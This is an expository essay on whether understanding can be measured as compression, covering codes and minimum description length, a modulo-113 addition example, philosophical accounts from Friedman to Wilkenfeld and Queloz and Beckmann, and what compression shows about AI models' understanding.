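# Understanding as Compression, and Description Length as a Measure of Understanding in AI Models

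## Codes, bits and the difference between a table and a rule

Understanding as compression is the view that to understand a body of facts is to have something shorter from which one can regenerate them. The standard example is Kepler, who, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) put it in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws. Versions of the view exist in the philosophy of science, information theory and AI research, where it has gained ground because training a large language model amounts to searching for a shorter encoding of text. The mathematics comes from the theory of codes, which measures descriptions in bits, and from the minimum description length principle, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between rival explanations of the same data. Researchers now apply these measures to AI models, but they disagree about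 whether a short description is a sign of understanding or only of efficient prediction.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances for a finite set of times. EQUATION uses the Newtonian formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP returns the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for only 76%, because the formula leaves out air friction. Two fictional scientists disagree about which program understands falling bodies better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, on the view that test performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and picks EQUATION, because its internal structure captures something about the process that generated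 the data.

Chen and colleagues work out what different accounts of understanding imply, without endorsing any of them. If understanding depends on what a system has inside, EQUATION does better, since it explicitly contains the dependence of distance on time. If understanding depends on ability, LOOK-UP does not automatically do better, because it fails for times missing from its table, while EQUATION still gives an answer. A requirement about causal history could help LOOK-UP a little, because if its entries came from real measurements, it arguably has a narrow understanding of those falls. If understanding requires subjective experience, it is unclear how to judge either system.

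The two programs also differ in size, because LOOK-UP grows with every observation added to it and EQUATION does not. To measure how much shorter a formula is than a table, we need a unit of length that applies to both.

### Bits and code lengths

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. Two bits can distinguish four cases, and three bits can distinguish eight. In general, identifying one of M equally likely values takes log₂ M bits. A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each possible outcome. The code length of a piece of data is the number of bits the code uses to encode it.

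If the letter a turns up in messages more often than b or c, it makes sense to give it a shorter codeword, such as 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c. A receiver can divide 01011 only into a, b, c, because no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10 and 01 would be ambiguous, since 010 could mean a followed by b or c followed by a. A code in which no codeword begins another is called a prefix code, and Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses prefix codes throughout.

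Short codewords are in limited supply. If L is the length of a codeword, the sum of 2^(−L) over all the codewords in a prefix code cannot exceed 1, a result known as the Kraft inequality. Once the sum reaches 1, shortening one codeword means lengthening another. Probabilities must also sum to 1, so every probability distribution corresponds to a code and every code to a distribution. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, an outcome with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and a certain outcome takes none. Real codewords have a whole number of bits, but the rounding hardly matters for a coder that treats a long message as a single outcome. According to *Information Capacity* (2025), arithmetic coding, a standard technique of this type, adds only a marginal overhead to the ideal length. Encoding data with the wrong probabilities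 takes more bits on average than encoding it with the right ones, which is why a short encoding is evidence of good prediction.

Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second has about four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern. A code based on those frequencies uses 0.32 bits for each 0 and 2.32 bits for each 1, or about 7,200 bits in total, so even a purely statistical regularity shortens the string by more than a quarter. The third records the tosses of a fair coin, and coding it saves nothing.

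There are 2^n strings of n bits, but far fewer strings that are much shorter, and each short string can describe only one original. So at most one string in 2^k can shrink by more than k bits, and fewer than one in a million can shrink by more than 20. This assumes that the code was chosen before the data was seen. After seeing a string, anyone can design a code that gives it the codeword 1, but that only moves the information from the message into the codebook, so the codebook has to be counted too.

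So far the compression has been lossless, so the decoder recovers the original exactly. Lossy compression, such as JPEG for photographs, discards information, and the decoder recovers an approximation. EQUATION on its own is a lossy compression of the measured distances, because it leaves out the effects of air and returns values that are only close to them. Adding a list of corrections would make it lossless, and small corrections take fewer bits than the distances themselves. Suppose the measurements run up to 10 metres in steps of a millimetre. Each distance is then one of about 10,000 possible values and takes 13.3 bits. If the formula is never off by more than 50 millimetres, each correction is one of 101 values and takes 6.7 bits, about half as many.

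A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. The computation depends on numerical settings called parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training automatically adjusts the parameters to lower the model's log loss, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) note in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, this is the same as minimising the average number of bits per token. A model that gave the actual next token a probability of 1/8 would need 3 bits to encode it.

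### Paying for the rule as well as the exceptions

A two-part code first gives a rule, or hypothesis, H and then gives the data D with the help of the rule, including whatever the rule gets wrong. Its length is

L(H) + L(D|H).

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis that makes this total smallest. Jorma Rissanen introduced it, together with the two-part code, in a 1978 paper. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarizes it as the claim that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them.

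Curve fitting shows why both terms are needed. For any n points with different x-values, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower passes through all of them. Its L(D|H) is as small as possible, but its coefficients take about as much space as the points did, and it usually predicts new points badly because it has fitted the random scatter. A straight line takes little space to describe but may leave large errors to encode. A fairly simple curve with a good but imperfect fit tends to give the smallest total. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes the same division for language models, with reusable regularities in the model part and sample-specific details in the residual.

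Queloz and Beckmann add that this counts as compression only if the rule and the residual together are shorter than the data were without a rule. A theory can do fairly well by other standards and still fail this test. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) used theories that permit some outcomes and exclude others to re-examine choices from a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The economist Reinhard Selten's established measure scores such a theory by its rate of correct predictions minus the share of possible outcomes it permits. The best of the theories had a positive score, but encoding the choices with it took more space than encoding them without a theory.

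L(H) is harder to define than L(D|H), which is −log₂ of the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data. The same hypothesis can be long in one notation and short in another, so L(H) depends on the choice of notation. Grünwald regards this as the main weakness of the two-part version of MDL. Later versions avoid it by measuring how wide a range of data a whole family of hypotheses could have fitted.

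The number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity. Cueva simulated people's valuations of lotteries under two economic theories, expected utility and the dual theory, each with two free parameters. The dual theory is more flexible and can often fit noisy data generated by expected utility better than expected utility can. When expected utility had generated the data, two standard criteria that penalise only the number of parameters identified it 48% of the time, no better than chance. MDL identified it 99% of the time, using complexity penalties of about 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for the dual theory. The number of parameters in a neural network is likely to be just as unreliable a guide to the complexity of what the network has learned.

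### The addition table modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It is a convenient example for counting bits because we know the true rule and because small networks can learn it, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

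There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and so 12,769 entries in the table. Each entry is one of 113 values and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits. As a plain list in an agreed order, the table comes to some 87,000 bits. The following line, in an invented but serviceable programming language where % stands for the remainder after division, produces the same list:

`for a<113: for b<113: print (a+b)%113`

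The program has 37 characters, which at 8 bits each makes 296 bits. It might be somewhat longer or shorter in another language, but a few hundred bits make little difference next to 87,000. The length of the shortest possible program is the table's Kolmogorov complexity, which raises separate difficulties.

There are stages between the list and the rule. Someone who noticed only that a + b equals b + a could drop nearly half of the table and keep 6,441 entries, at about 43,900 bits. Someone who noticed that each row is the previous row shifted by one place could keep a single row, at 771 bits, and an instruction for shifting it. If the entries were random, there would be no pattern to use, and the plain list would almost certainly be close to the shortest description available.

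Now suppose we replace 1% of the entries, 128 of them, with wrong values picked at random. The rule no longer reproduces the table, so a lossless description has to list the exceptions. Each exception needs a position, one out of 12,769, which takes 13.6 bits, and a value, one out of the 112 wrong ones, which takes 6.8. That is about 20 bits per exception, or roughly 2,600 bits in total. Adding the rule brings the description to about 2,900 bits, a thirtieth of the length of the plain list. A more efficient code could save another 700 bits or so, because the order of the exceptions carries no information. Even with the less efficient code, the rule and its exceptions take fewer bits than the plain list until about a third of the table is wrong.

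On the corrupted table, the list scores 100% and the bare rule 99%, so ranking them by score gives the same order as for LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Ranking them by total description length reverses that order by a wide margin.

Whether an entry counts as an exception depends on the rule. If the copyist had added 1 to every entry in a single row, 113 entries would be wrong, but one extra clause in the program would cover them all. Grünwald makes the general point that noise, in MDL, is whatever remains to be encoded after a hypothesis is chosen, and that nobody can rule out another hypothesis that would leave less.

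### Three measures of a model's compression

Papers that describe an AI model as compressing something may measure different things. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers mean compression of the network's weights while others mean compression of its internal representations, and that it has remained unclear whether these are aspects of one property or separate properties with the same name. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish compressing data with a model from compressing the model itself.

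Predictive compression measures how few bits it takes to encode unseen data using a model, not counting the model's own length. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains on a random 30% of the modulo-113 table, about 3,830 pairs, and tests on the other 8,939 or so. A list of the training answers does not help with the test pairs, so the best option is to treat all 113 answers as equally likely, which takes 6.82 bits per pair, or about 61,000 bits for the whole test. Given the rule, the same answers take no bits. LOOK-UP has the same limitation as the list when someone asks about a new time.

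If the list covers all 12,769 pairs, however, this difference disappears. The list and the rule both give every correct entry a probability of 1, so L(D|H) is zero for each, and they score the same on any test of the listed pairs. They still differ in L(H), which is about 87,000 bits for the list and 296 for the rule. This is a difference in structural compactness, meaning how short a model's learned internal rules are.

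Those rules can't be seen directly in a large network, so researchers usually estimate compactness through the model description length, the number of bits needed to specify the trained network, or its behaviour to a stated precision. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives one method, which is to round the parameters to a small set of values, compress the result with a lossless file compressor and measure the size of the output. Such an estimate can be much too high. A network might perform modular addition perfectly even though its compressed file is thousands of times longer than the one-line program.

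Intrinsic dimension describes a model's internal states as it runs. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the largest model that Cheng and colleagues examined. These lists could lie anywhere in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but they may occupy a much thinner region. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to locate a point within that region. For instance, if a network placed the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, the angle alone would locate each one, so the dimension would be one however many coordinates the network used. A low dimension does not guarantee a short rule, though. If the numbers were arranged around the circle in random order, the dimension would still be one, but writing down that order would take about 612 bits, twice the length of the addition program.

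## Understanding as compression in epistemology

Philosophers of science connected understanding with economy of description before Rissanen introduced MDL, though they counted laws and arguments instead of bits. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what about a scientific explanation gives us understanding. Being able to predict an event is not enough, since a barometer lets us predict a storm but not understand why it occurs. Familiarity is not enough either. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but could not say why they behave as they do, and physicists often explain familiar things, such as the reflection of light, by much less familiar ones, such as electromagnetic waves.

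Friedman drew his answer from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists had three separate facts about gases: how pressure, volume and temperature vary together (the Boyle–Charles law), how fast gases diffuse (Graham's law), and how much heat it takes to warm them. All three follow from the single assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also yield the orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth. If the kinetic theory had accounted for only one of the three, Friedman argues, we would have replaced one brute fact with another. On this view, science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. The facts that remain can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, but our picture of the world as a whole becomes easier to understand. This is also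 Friedman's reply to the old complaint that science only exchanges one mystery for another.

The difficulty is how to count facts. Joining four laws with "and" produces one sentence, and nobody understands more as a result. Going the other way, anyone can split a law S into two sentences, P and "if P then S", where P is some consequence of S. Friedman's remedy is to divide a sentence only into parts that are acceptable independently of it, meaning that we could have sufficient grounds for accepting each part without having sufficient grounds for the whole. Boyle's law and Kepler's laws each have their own evidence, so their conjunction still counts as several laws. Our only reason for believing "if P then S" may be that we already believe S, so that split does not count. Let K-card(Δ) be the smallest number of indivisible sentences that together are equivalent to a set of laws Δ. A new law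 S then reduces the set when

K-card(Δ ∪ {S}) < K-card(Δ),

because the old laws now follow from S and no longer need a separate entry. Friedman admits to having little to say about when one sentence is acceptable independently of another, and the whole count depends on it.

### From counting patterns to scoring hypotheses

Philip Kitcher argued in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), and at greater length in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), that scientists advance understanding by using the same patterns of argument again and again. An argument pattern is a template made up of sentences with gaps, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", instructions for filling the gaps (here with a gene variant and a trait), and a record of which lines are premises and which lines follow from which. A set of patterns has more unifying power the more conclusions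 it yields, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more stringent those patterns are. The stringency requirement excludes templates so loose that any argument would fit them. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing these three criteria against each other and accepts that some cases may have no definite answer.

A set of patterns can do well on Kitcher's criteria without explaining anything. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) takes any respectable pattern and builds a second one that derives each of the same conclusions from itself. The new pattern has as many conclusions and is at least as stringent. Kitcher had proposed a rule against patterns that could yield any sentence if their filling instructions were changed, but Gijsbers points out that "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes it. Such patterns do well because Kitcher's criteria do not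 penalize premises. In a two-part code, stating every conclusion as a premise would take as many bits as stating the conclusions.

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert published a theory in 1994 that penalises premises. As Gijsbers summarises it, they divide what a person believes into a basis and whatever the person can infer from the basis. Observations score zero if they are in the basis and above zero if the person can infer them. Hypotheses in the basis score below zero, and complex ones score lower than simple ones. For example, if a hypothesis scores −3 and each observation it accounts for scores 1, it must account for at least four observations to improve the total. Deriving a fact from itself adds nothing to the total, since the fact stays in the basis. Maximising the total score is close to minimising L(H) + L(D|H), with the observations left in the basis as the exceptions, although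 Schurz and Lambert do not fix the values and can rank only some pairs of belief systems.

Even so, Gijsbers concludes that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the sun's position, but the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher tried to derive this asymmetry from unifying power, but Gijsbers thinks he failed. Schurz and Lambert added separate causal principles to their theory.

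### Wilkenfeld's definition

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) measures the length of descriptions instead of counting laws, and extends the idea beyond science to understanding of any kind, including of proofs, people and paintings. By his definition, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that she has an accurate representation of it with a shorter description length, and a process for unpacking that representation into more information of a useful kind.

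Wilkenfeld starts with what it means for one person to understand something better than another, because he thinks that whether someone understands it at all depends on such comparisons and on how much understanding the context requires. He understands first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some", by classroom standards, but perhaps not if he were competing for a job with the logician Alfred Tarski. The kind of information that is useful also depends on the context. Being able to prove more theorems than an examiner asks for counts towards understanding logic, because theorems are the right kind of information, but knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses does not. Some of the information must also be about which facts are relevant, so a person who can produce many facts but cannot tell which ones matter does not count as understanding more.

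Wilkenfeld treats the accuracy requirement as provisional. Philosophers disagree about whether chemists who explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, understood combustion, and he is willing to drop the requirement if the arguments show that they did. He measures description length with the simple two-part code, assuming that the choice of language makes little difference.

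Under this definition, one person understands better than another if they generate more from a representation of the same length, or the same amount from a shorter one. It is unclear who understands better when one person generates more but from a longer representation. It is also unclear whether the process for unpacking the representation counts toward its length. If it does not, a person could shorten the representation by moving information into the process, as one can shorten a message by moving information into the codebook.

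Wilkenfeld's main example is a proof of soundness. A logical system is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The standard proof is by induction on the length of a derivation: one assumes that all shorter derivations preserve truth, and shows that they still do after one more step by any of the rules. When Wilkenfeld was in graduate school, another student memorised an entire soundness proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been stuck. A seasoned logician remembers only the plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and works out the rest. If she wrote the proof out three times, she would probably use different words each time. She too would be stuck if she forgot the rules or how induction works, but she can produce far more than she has memorised.

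Their exam scripts might be equally good, just as the list and the rule for the modulo-113 table give the same entries. The difference appears when a step is missing. The case is evidence for a definition of understanding only if the reader agrees that the student understood little, and Wilkenfeld acknowledges that he relies mainly on his own intuitions about cases.

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) is a historical example. According to Wilkenfeld, most of its important results fit into a few principles of supply and demand that high-school textbooks can state simply. With those principles, a person can predict what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast while knowing little about how the economy is organised. Someone who can unpack them further understands more, as Smith did when he foresaw the problem of monopolies. Many of the ideas had circulated for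 years, so the gain came largely from better description rather than new data. The compression is lossy because supply and demand alone let us predict which way a price will move but not by how much. It is still useful because the direction is often what we want to know.

### Lateness, good memories and calculators

One objection is that some understanding seems to involve no compression. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she knows why he is late, but she has nothing to unpack. He answers that his definition only ranks how well people understand something, so his daughter can have some understanding even though his spouse understands his lateness better. His spouse has sat through such meetings and can say what makes them overrun and how he probably felt. But she draws on years of experience to do this. If that experience counts towards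 the length of her representation, hers is much longer than the child's, and the definition doesn't rank the two.

Wilkenfeld argues that people with excellent memories are not at a disadvantage in understanding, even though they have no need to compress, because a person can hold the same information in both memorised and compressed form. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, and he can also work out products by repeated addition. His daughter, who is still learning, has only the addition method, and he thinks it is right to say that she understands single-digit multiplication. His memorised table frees him to work on harder things such as algebra, but it is not itself understanding.

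A similar worry concerns scientists who need computers, because the definition covers only what people can generate themselves. Wilkenfeld argues that such scientists still have some understanding, because they know what kind of result their theory should predict, know the theory well enough to set up the calculation, and can reason from the result once they remember it. The astronomer Saul Perlmutter understands a certain class of supernova largely because he remembers calculations that he could not repeat unaided. A person who knows only which button starts the program, or only whom to ask, understands very little.

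Wilkenfeld makes his one real concession in a case of curve fitting, where 22 noisy data points come from a quadratic function. He thinks a tenth-degree polynomial is a shorter description of the points than the quadratic plus the error at each point. He therefore accepts that the polynomial gives more understanding of those 22 points taken alone, even though it seems better to remember the quadratic, since it is the real function. The quadratic gives more understanding only when we want to know how the points fit into the wider world, because it lets us predict new points more accurately.

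He may have conceded more than he had to. A tenth-degree polynomial has 11 coefficients and cannot, in general, pass exactly through 22 noisy points, so its errors need encoding too. It has eight more coefficients than the quadratic, which add 80 bits at 10 bits each, or 3.6 bits per point. To make up for this, its errors would have to be about twelve times smaller than the quadratic's, which is unlikely with noisy data. The concession still matters in principle, because a false rule can sometimes happen to give the shortest description of a small data set.

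### Whether compression or usefulness does the work

A commentator on Wilkenfeld's paper suggested that its examples work because the people in them can do useful things, not because of compression, so understanding could simply be useful knowledge. Wilkenfeld replies that a person who understands can apply what she knows to new cases, which knowledge alone does not guarantee. He adds that it would be odd to rate the ability to draw one new consequence from a mathematical theory as highly as the ability to produce entirely new proofs. He concludes that the ratio of what a person can generate to what she has stored must matter, and that accepting this means accepting compression.

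That argument is less decisive than it looks, because cases like Adam Smith's cannot separate usefulness from compression. If there is no limit to the questions, nobody can store all the answers, so anyone who keeps answering correctly must have something shorter than a list. Usefulness and compression can be separated when the subject is finite. Suppose one child knows the 12-by-12 multiplication table by heart and another works out each entry by addition. They give the same answers, and the first child is faster. Usefulness gives no reason to rank her lower, but Wilkenfeld's definition does, provided that the addition method is the shorter representation. The second child can also work out 13 × 14, but that ability concerns multiplication in general rather than the table.

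Wilkenfeld's own test compares the definition with his earlier theory, on which understanding meant having representations that one can manipulate in useful ways. He imagines someone who can correct mistakes in a proof only by reciting long memorised passages, and so has the useful ability without the compression. He also imagines a logician who has compressed the proof but lacks the abilities to correct or adapt it, because she is so careful that she never makes a mistake to correct, and so convinced that classical logic is the only true logic that she would never adapt the proof to another system. Wilkenfeld judges that the logician understands the proof and the reciter does not. Readers who think of understanding as an ability may disagree about the logician.

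### Causes, knowledge and the Sheffer stroke

Wilkenfeld says his view shares the central insight of unificationism, but he thinks it avoids an objection from Paul Humphreys. Logicians can define all the usual connectives from a single one, the Sheffer stroke, where A|B means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A|A, and "A or B" becomes (A|A)|(B|B). A logic based on the stroke has fewer basic elements and so seems more unified, yet people find it harder to understand. Wilkenfeld's explanation is that most people merely memorise the stroke system, which is not compression because they cannot use it to reconstruct anything.

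That explanation relies on facts about people, but another uses description length alone. "A or B or C" uses three letters in ordinary notation and ten when written with strokes, so longer formulas can cancel the savings from having fewer basic elements. Definitions could shorten the formulas again, but they would bring back "not", "and" and "or". The number of basic elements is therefore a poor guide to how much a logical system compresses.

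On causal accounts, understanding an event means knowing its causes. Wilkenfeld agrees that causes usually help, since a general causal claim lets us work out many particular facts. But people also understand mathematical proofs, which involve no causes. Even with events, the causes may not be the main thing to know. Someone may understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand chiefly as the event that started the First World War, and can infer from this that the victim was important and the killers were probably foreigners. Wilkenfeld reports drawing those conclusions himself before he looked up the details. Another example is Kitcher's party trick, in which a telephone cord seems to be knotted around a pair of scissors and a victim tries to free them. Pointing out which twists the shape of the tangle allows explains the victim's failure better than listing every tug and twist.

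Stephen Grimm has argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Wilkenfeld argues against this with a case from Alison Hills, in which a student learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general. Her usually reliable history teacher then tells her that Napoleon was not a great general, and she ignores the teacher. According to Hills, the student still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows why, because she has good reason to doubt it. An account of understanding as compression easily explains why she still understands, since she can reconstruct just as much as before. The case is limited evidence about the ordinary concept of understanding, because a study by Wilkenfeld, David Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo gave some support to Grimm's view that people do not separate understanding from knowledge in this way. Wilkenfeld prefers to conclude that philosophers have set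 the standard for knowledge too high.

### Human limits and machines

Another objection is that some compression is worthless. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a person could remember a rule for the run and learn the remaining symbols by rote. This would shorten the description without improving the person's understanding of the proof. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition is about people, and that it would be very surprising if any person could store a proof that way. The compression that people can use does tend to bring understanding. For example, patterns of colour are usually a bad way to understand a painting, but knowing that the next patch will probably be blue does help with Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*.

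Wilkenfeld also appeals to human limits to answer the objection that science makes the world more complicated. Statistical mechanics, for example, explains heat by the motion of huge numbers of molecules, and it is harder than the facts about heat that it explains. Wilkenfeld argues that if a full theory is too complicated for a person to hold in her mind, it cannot be what we credit her with when we say she understands. She must have something simpler from which she can recover the details she needs. In most contexts, we would say someone understands heat if she knows the general principles, even if she cannot state the theorems.

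Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a state of persons, and he remarks that AI researchers who want computers to understand are usually trying to mimic the human kind. He also says that storing a proof by its symbol patterns would be a fine method for a computer. These remarks leave open how his account applies to machines. If human limits are part of what understanding is, then a machine whose compression no person could use does not understand, however short its description. If those limits are only a fact about humans, then his reply about symbol patterns does not carry over to machines, and we need another way to tell valuable regularities from trivial ones. Wilkenfeld tentatively suggests that his account could let us compare degrees of understanding by measuring degrees of compression. For a machine, the meaning of such a measurement would depend on whether human limits are part of understanding.

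### Compressible graphs

Wilkenfeld leaves the form of the compressed representation open. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) proposes that it is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points with links between them. The points might stand for facts, causes or places, and the links for the relations between them. One reason for the proposal is a thought experiment by the philosopher Georgi Gardiner, in which two robots have the same information on a topic. The first stores it as a list of propositions, and the second also stores the connections between them, in something like hyperlinks. Gardiner argues that the second robot is in the more valuable state, and that adding propositions to the first robot's list would not make up the difference.

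Morales Carbonell proposes three conditions as necessary for understanding something, but not as a full definition of understanding. A person needs one or more internal graphs, some mapping between the graphs and the thing understood, and the ability to use and change the graphs. An internal graph can compress the structure of the world, and the person can then compress the graph further.

For example, a graph of four points, a, b, c and d, might have the links a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d. Instead of listing these links, one can compress the description by saying that every pair is linked and then removing a–d and b–d. This saves little in such a small graph, but in a graph of 100 points with every pair linked except ten, the summary and its ten corrections would replace a list of 4,940 links. This kind of description is a two-part code, in which the summary is the hypothesis and the corrections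 are the exceptions.

Graphs also have properties that description length does not measure, such as how many links someone could lose before the graph splits into separate pieces. Morales Carbonell suggests that such properties could matter to understanding alongside compression, and in some cases more. Measuring how far an internal graph compresses the world would require a complete description of the world, so in practice we can only compare one representation with another. A shorter graph may also be worse for a particular task if it takes more work to unpack. Whether human minds store what they understand as graphs is an empirical question.

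### Reduction without understanding

Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, attacks the assumption that having fewer basic beliefs makes the world easier to understand. Shaffer argues against Friedman and Kitcher, but the argument also bears on compression. Shaffer describes three ways in which a small set of basic beliefs could fail to provide understanding. People might attribute everything to a few inscrutable powers. They might adopt a theory with few basic ideas that are harder to grasp than the theories they replace, which Shaffer thinks is plausibly true of string theory, a proposed unification of general relativity and quantum mechanics. Or their basic beliefs might contradict one another, so that in classical logic every statement follows from them, including all the true ones.

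Description length handles inscrutable powers and contradictions better than counting beliefs does. A power that could have produced any outcome does not make the actual outcome more probable than the others, so it saves no bits when we describe what happened. A contradiction implies false statements as well as true ones, so it does not help us pick out the true ones. Wilkenfeld mentions this problem in a note and adds that the representation must not generate too much false information. Difficult concepts at least add to L(H), because it measures the length of a theory's statement rather than the number of its principles.

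Shaffer also objects that nobody could carry out unification. To find the simplest overall system of beliefs, we would have to compare all the candidates and check each for consistency, which would take an unrealistic amount of computation even for fairly small systems. Wilkenfeld's account is less vulnerable to this objection because he compares what two people can generate about one object and does not require either to find the best possible description.

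Shaffer argues that even when a theory is short, consistent and accurate, we must also grasp what its basic terms mean, and calls this semantic understanding. The physicist Werner Heisenberg similarly distinguished a theory's mathematical formalism from the concepts needed to understand the phenomena. A student might learn the equations of quantum mechanics and use them to predict the result of any experiment correctly, without any idea what the symbols refer to. By Wilkenfeld's definition she would understand a great deal, at least where predictions are the useful information. On Shaffer's account she would have only part of scientific understanding, which requires both reducing a limited body of facts to a theory simple enough for people to grasp and understanding that theory's basic terms.

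## Whether compression and understanding can come apart

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put the view in its strongest form: "comprehension is compression". A single clear case of one without the other would refute this claim. Queloz and Beckmann agree that the two are closely connected but deny that they are identical. They begin with a case where compression seems to add nothing to anyone's understanding.

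Suppose a stenographer makes Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions much shorter by using brief signs for recurring terms. Kepler's laws also shorten the catalogue, but only the laws help us understand the planets. The number of bits saved can't explain the difference, because if Brahe had written wordily enough, the shorthand would have saved more than the laws did. The shorthand exploits the repetition of terms, while Kepler's laws exploit the relation between a planet's position and the date. If someone shuffled the dates in the catalogue, the shorthand would work as well as before, but the laws would lose most of their savings.

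### Competence, models and teaching

Queloz and Beckmann explain the difference with three theses. The first concerns why people have a concept of understanding. We rely on pilots, doctors and teachers, and we want to know whom to trust and learn from. We are looking for robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably in unfamiliar situations as well as routine ones. A track record takes time to collect and mostly covers routine cases, so we look instead for something in a person's mind that would make her competence robust. We can check for it quickly by asking her to state a principle or answer a what-if question. A novice driver may know only that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that fluid carries heat from the engine to the radiator and that a faulty thermostat can block it, so he can work out which repair would help.

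Under this thesis, understanding is a proxy for robust competence, but the two are not the same. Competence can also come from other sources. Achilles, for example, succeeded in battle more because of his strength and reflexes than because of any theory of combat.

The second thesis is that to understand a domain is to have a mental model of it, an internal representation whose parts are related to each other much as the parts of the domain are. A person with such a model can make predictions, and she does not have to store separately what she can predict. For example, an hourly record of rain or dry weather takes 24 bits a day. Suppose that at most one cold front arrives each day and that it always brings six hours of rain, ending before midnight. Someone who knows this needs one bit to record whether a front came and, if one did, 4.2 bits to record which of the 19 possible hours the rain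 started. She saves at least 18 bits a day, so within twelve days she would save more than the 200 bits that the rule might take to state.

This is why Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding: the shorter description is a by-product of having a model. By their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a model, sensitive to the domain's structure, that facilitates predicting and compressing data in that domain. The understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, more accurate or wider in scope. They therefore reject the claim that understanding is compression, but keep compression as a necessary condition and as one measure of depth. Their view is closer to Wilkenfeld's than the shadow metaphor suggests, since he also requires an accurate representation and a way of using it.

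Their third thesis is about the form that human understanding takes. Prediction alone might favour ever more complicated models. Limited memory rules out the most complicated ones, but Queloz and Beckmann think it does not explain why people prize a handful of principles that a teacher can state in one sitting. They attribute this to social life. An expert has to demonstrate her understanding to earn trust, and a teacher has to pass it on through the narrow channel of conversation. They express the resulting trade-off as choosing the model M that minimises

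L(D_future | M) + λL(M),

where λ is the weight a person gives to simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer interested in what is peculiar to one culture may set it low. Nobody has the future data yet, so people have to use past data in its place, and with λ = 1 this becomes the MDL principle. The social part of the argument is a hypothesis about what the concept is for. It is hard to say how much of our taste for short principles it accounts for, because poor memories and the risk of fitting noise would push us the same way.

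### Opaque understanding in AI

Queloz and Beckmann use the term "opaque understanding" for high predictive power that comes from a model too complex for anyone to communicate. A system may end up with this kind of understanding if it is under pressure to predict but not to teach or to justify itself. They count many deep learning systems and large climate models as examples. Newton's mechanics is their example of elegant understanding, which combines a simple model with accurate prediction. On this account, we should expect current AI systems to be inscrutable, because their training aims mainly at predictive accuracy.

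Using L(M) to measure both length and legibility is a problem, because a short statement can be hard to read. In 1917 the logician Jean Nicod derived standard propositional logic from a single axiom written with the Sheffer stroke. The axiom fits on one line, but hardly anyone can read it. Formulas written with strokes are longer, which Queloz and Beckmann call a false economy. That extra length explains why we don't reason with them, but not why the axiom itself is so hard to read. A machine might likewise hold a short rule in a form that no person could follow, and its understanding would then be opaque because of our limits as readers rather than the rule's length.

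### What the zip file has found

A zip program looks for repeated strings and gives common symbols shorter codewords. It can shorten a novel considerably, but nobody thinks it understands the plot. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the program is still sensitive to some structure, because it in effect treats certain symbols and strings as more likely than others. They cite Gregoire Delétang and colleagues, who turned a standard file compressor into a crude generator of new data. Its output was noisy but reflected patterns in the files.

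They conclude that compression is "promiscuous", meaning that the same data can be shortened by grasping very different structures. The useful question about any compressor is which structure it has found. They ask whether a language model has picked up only relations among words or also relations in the world that the words describe. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued that predicting text sufficiently well requires picking up the relations in the world.

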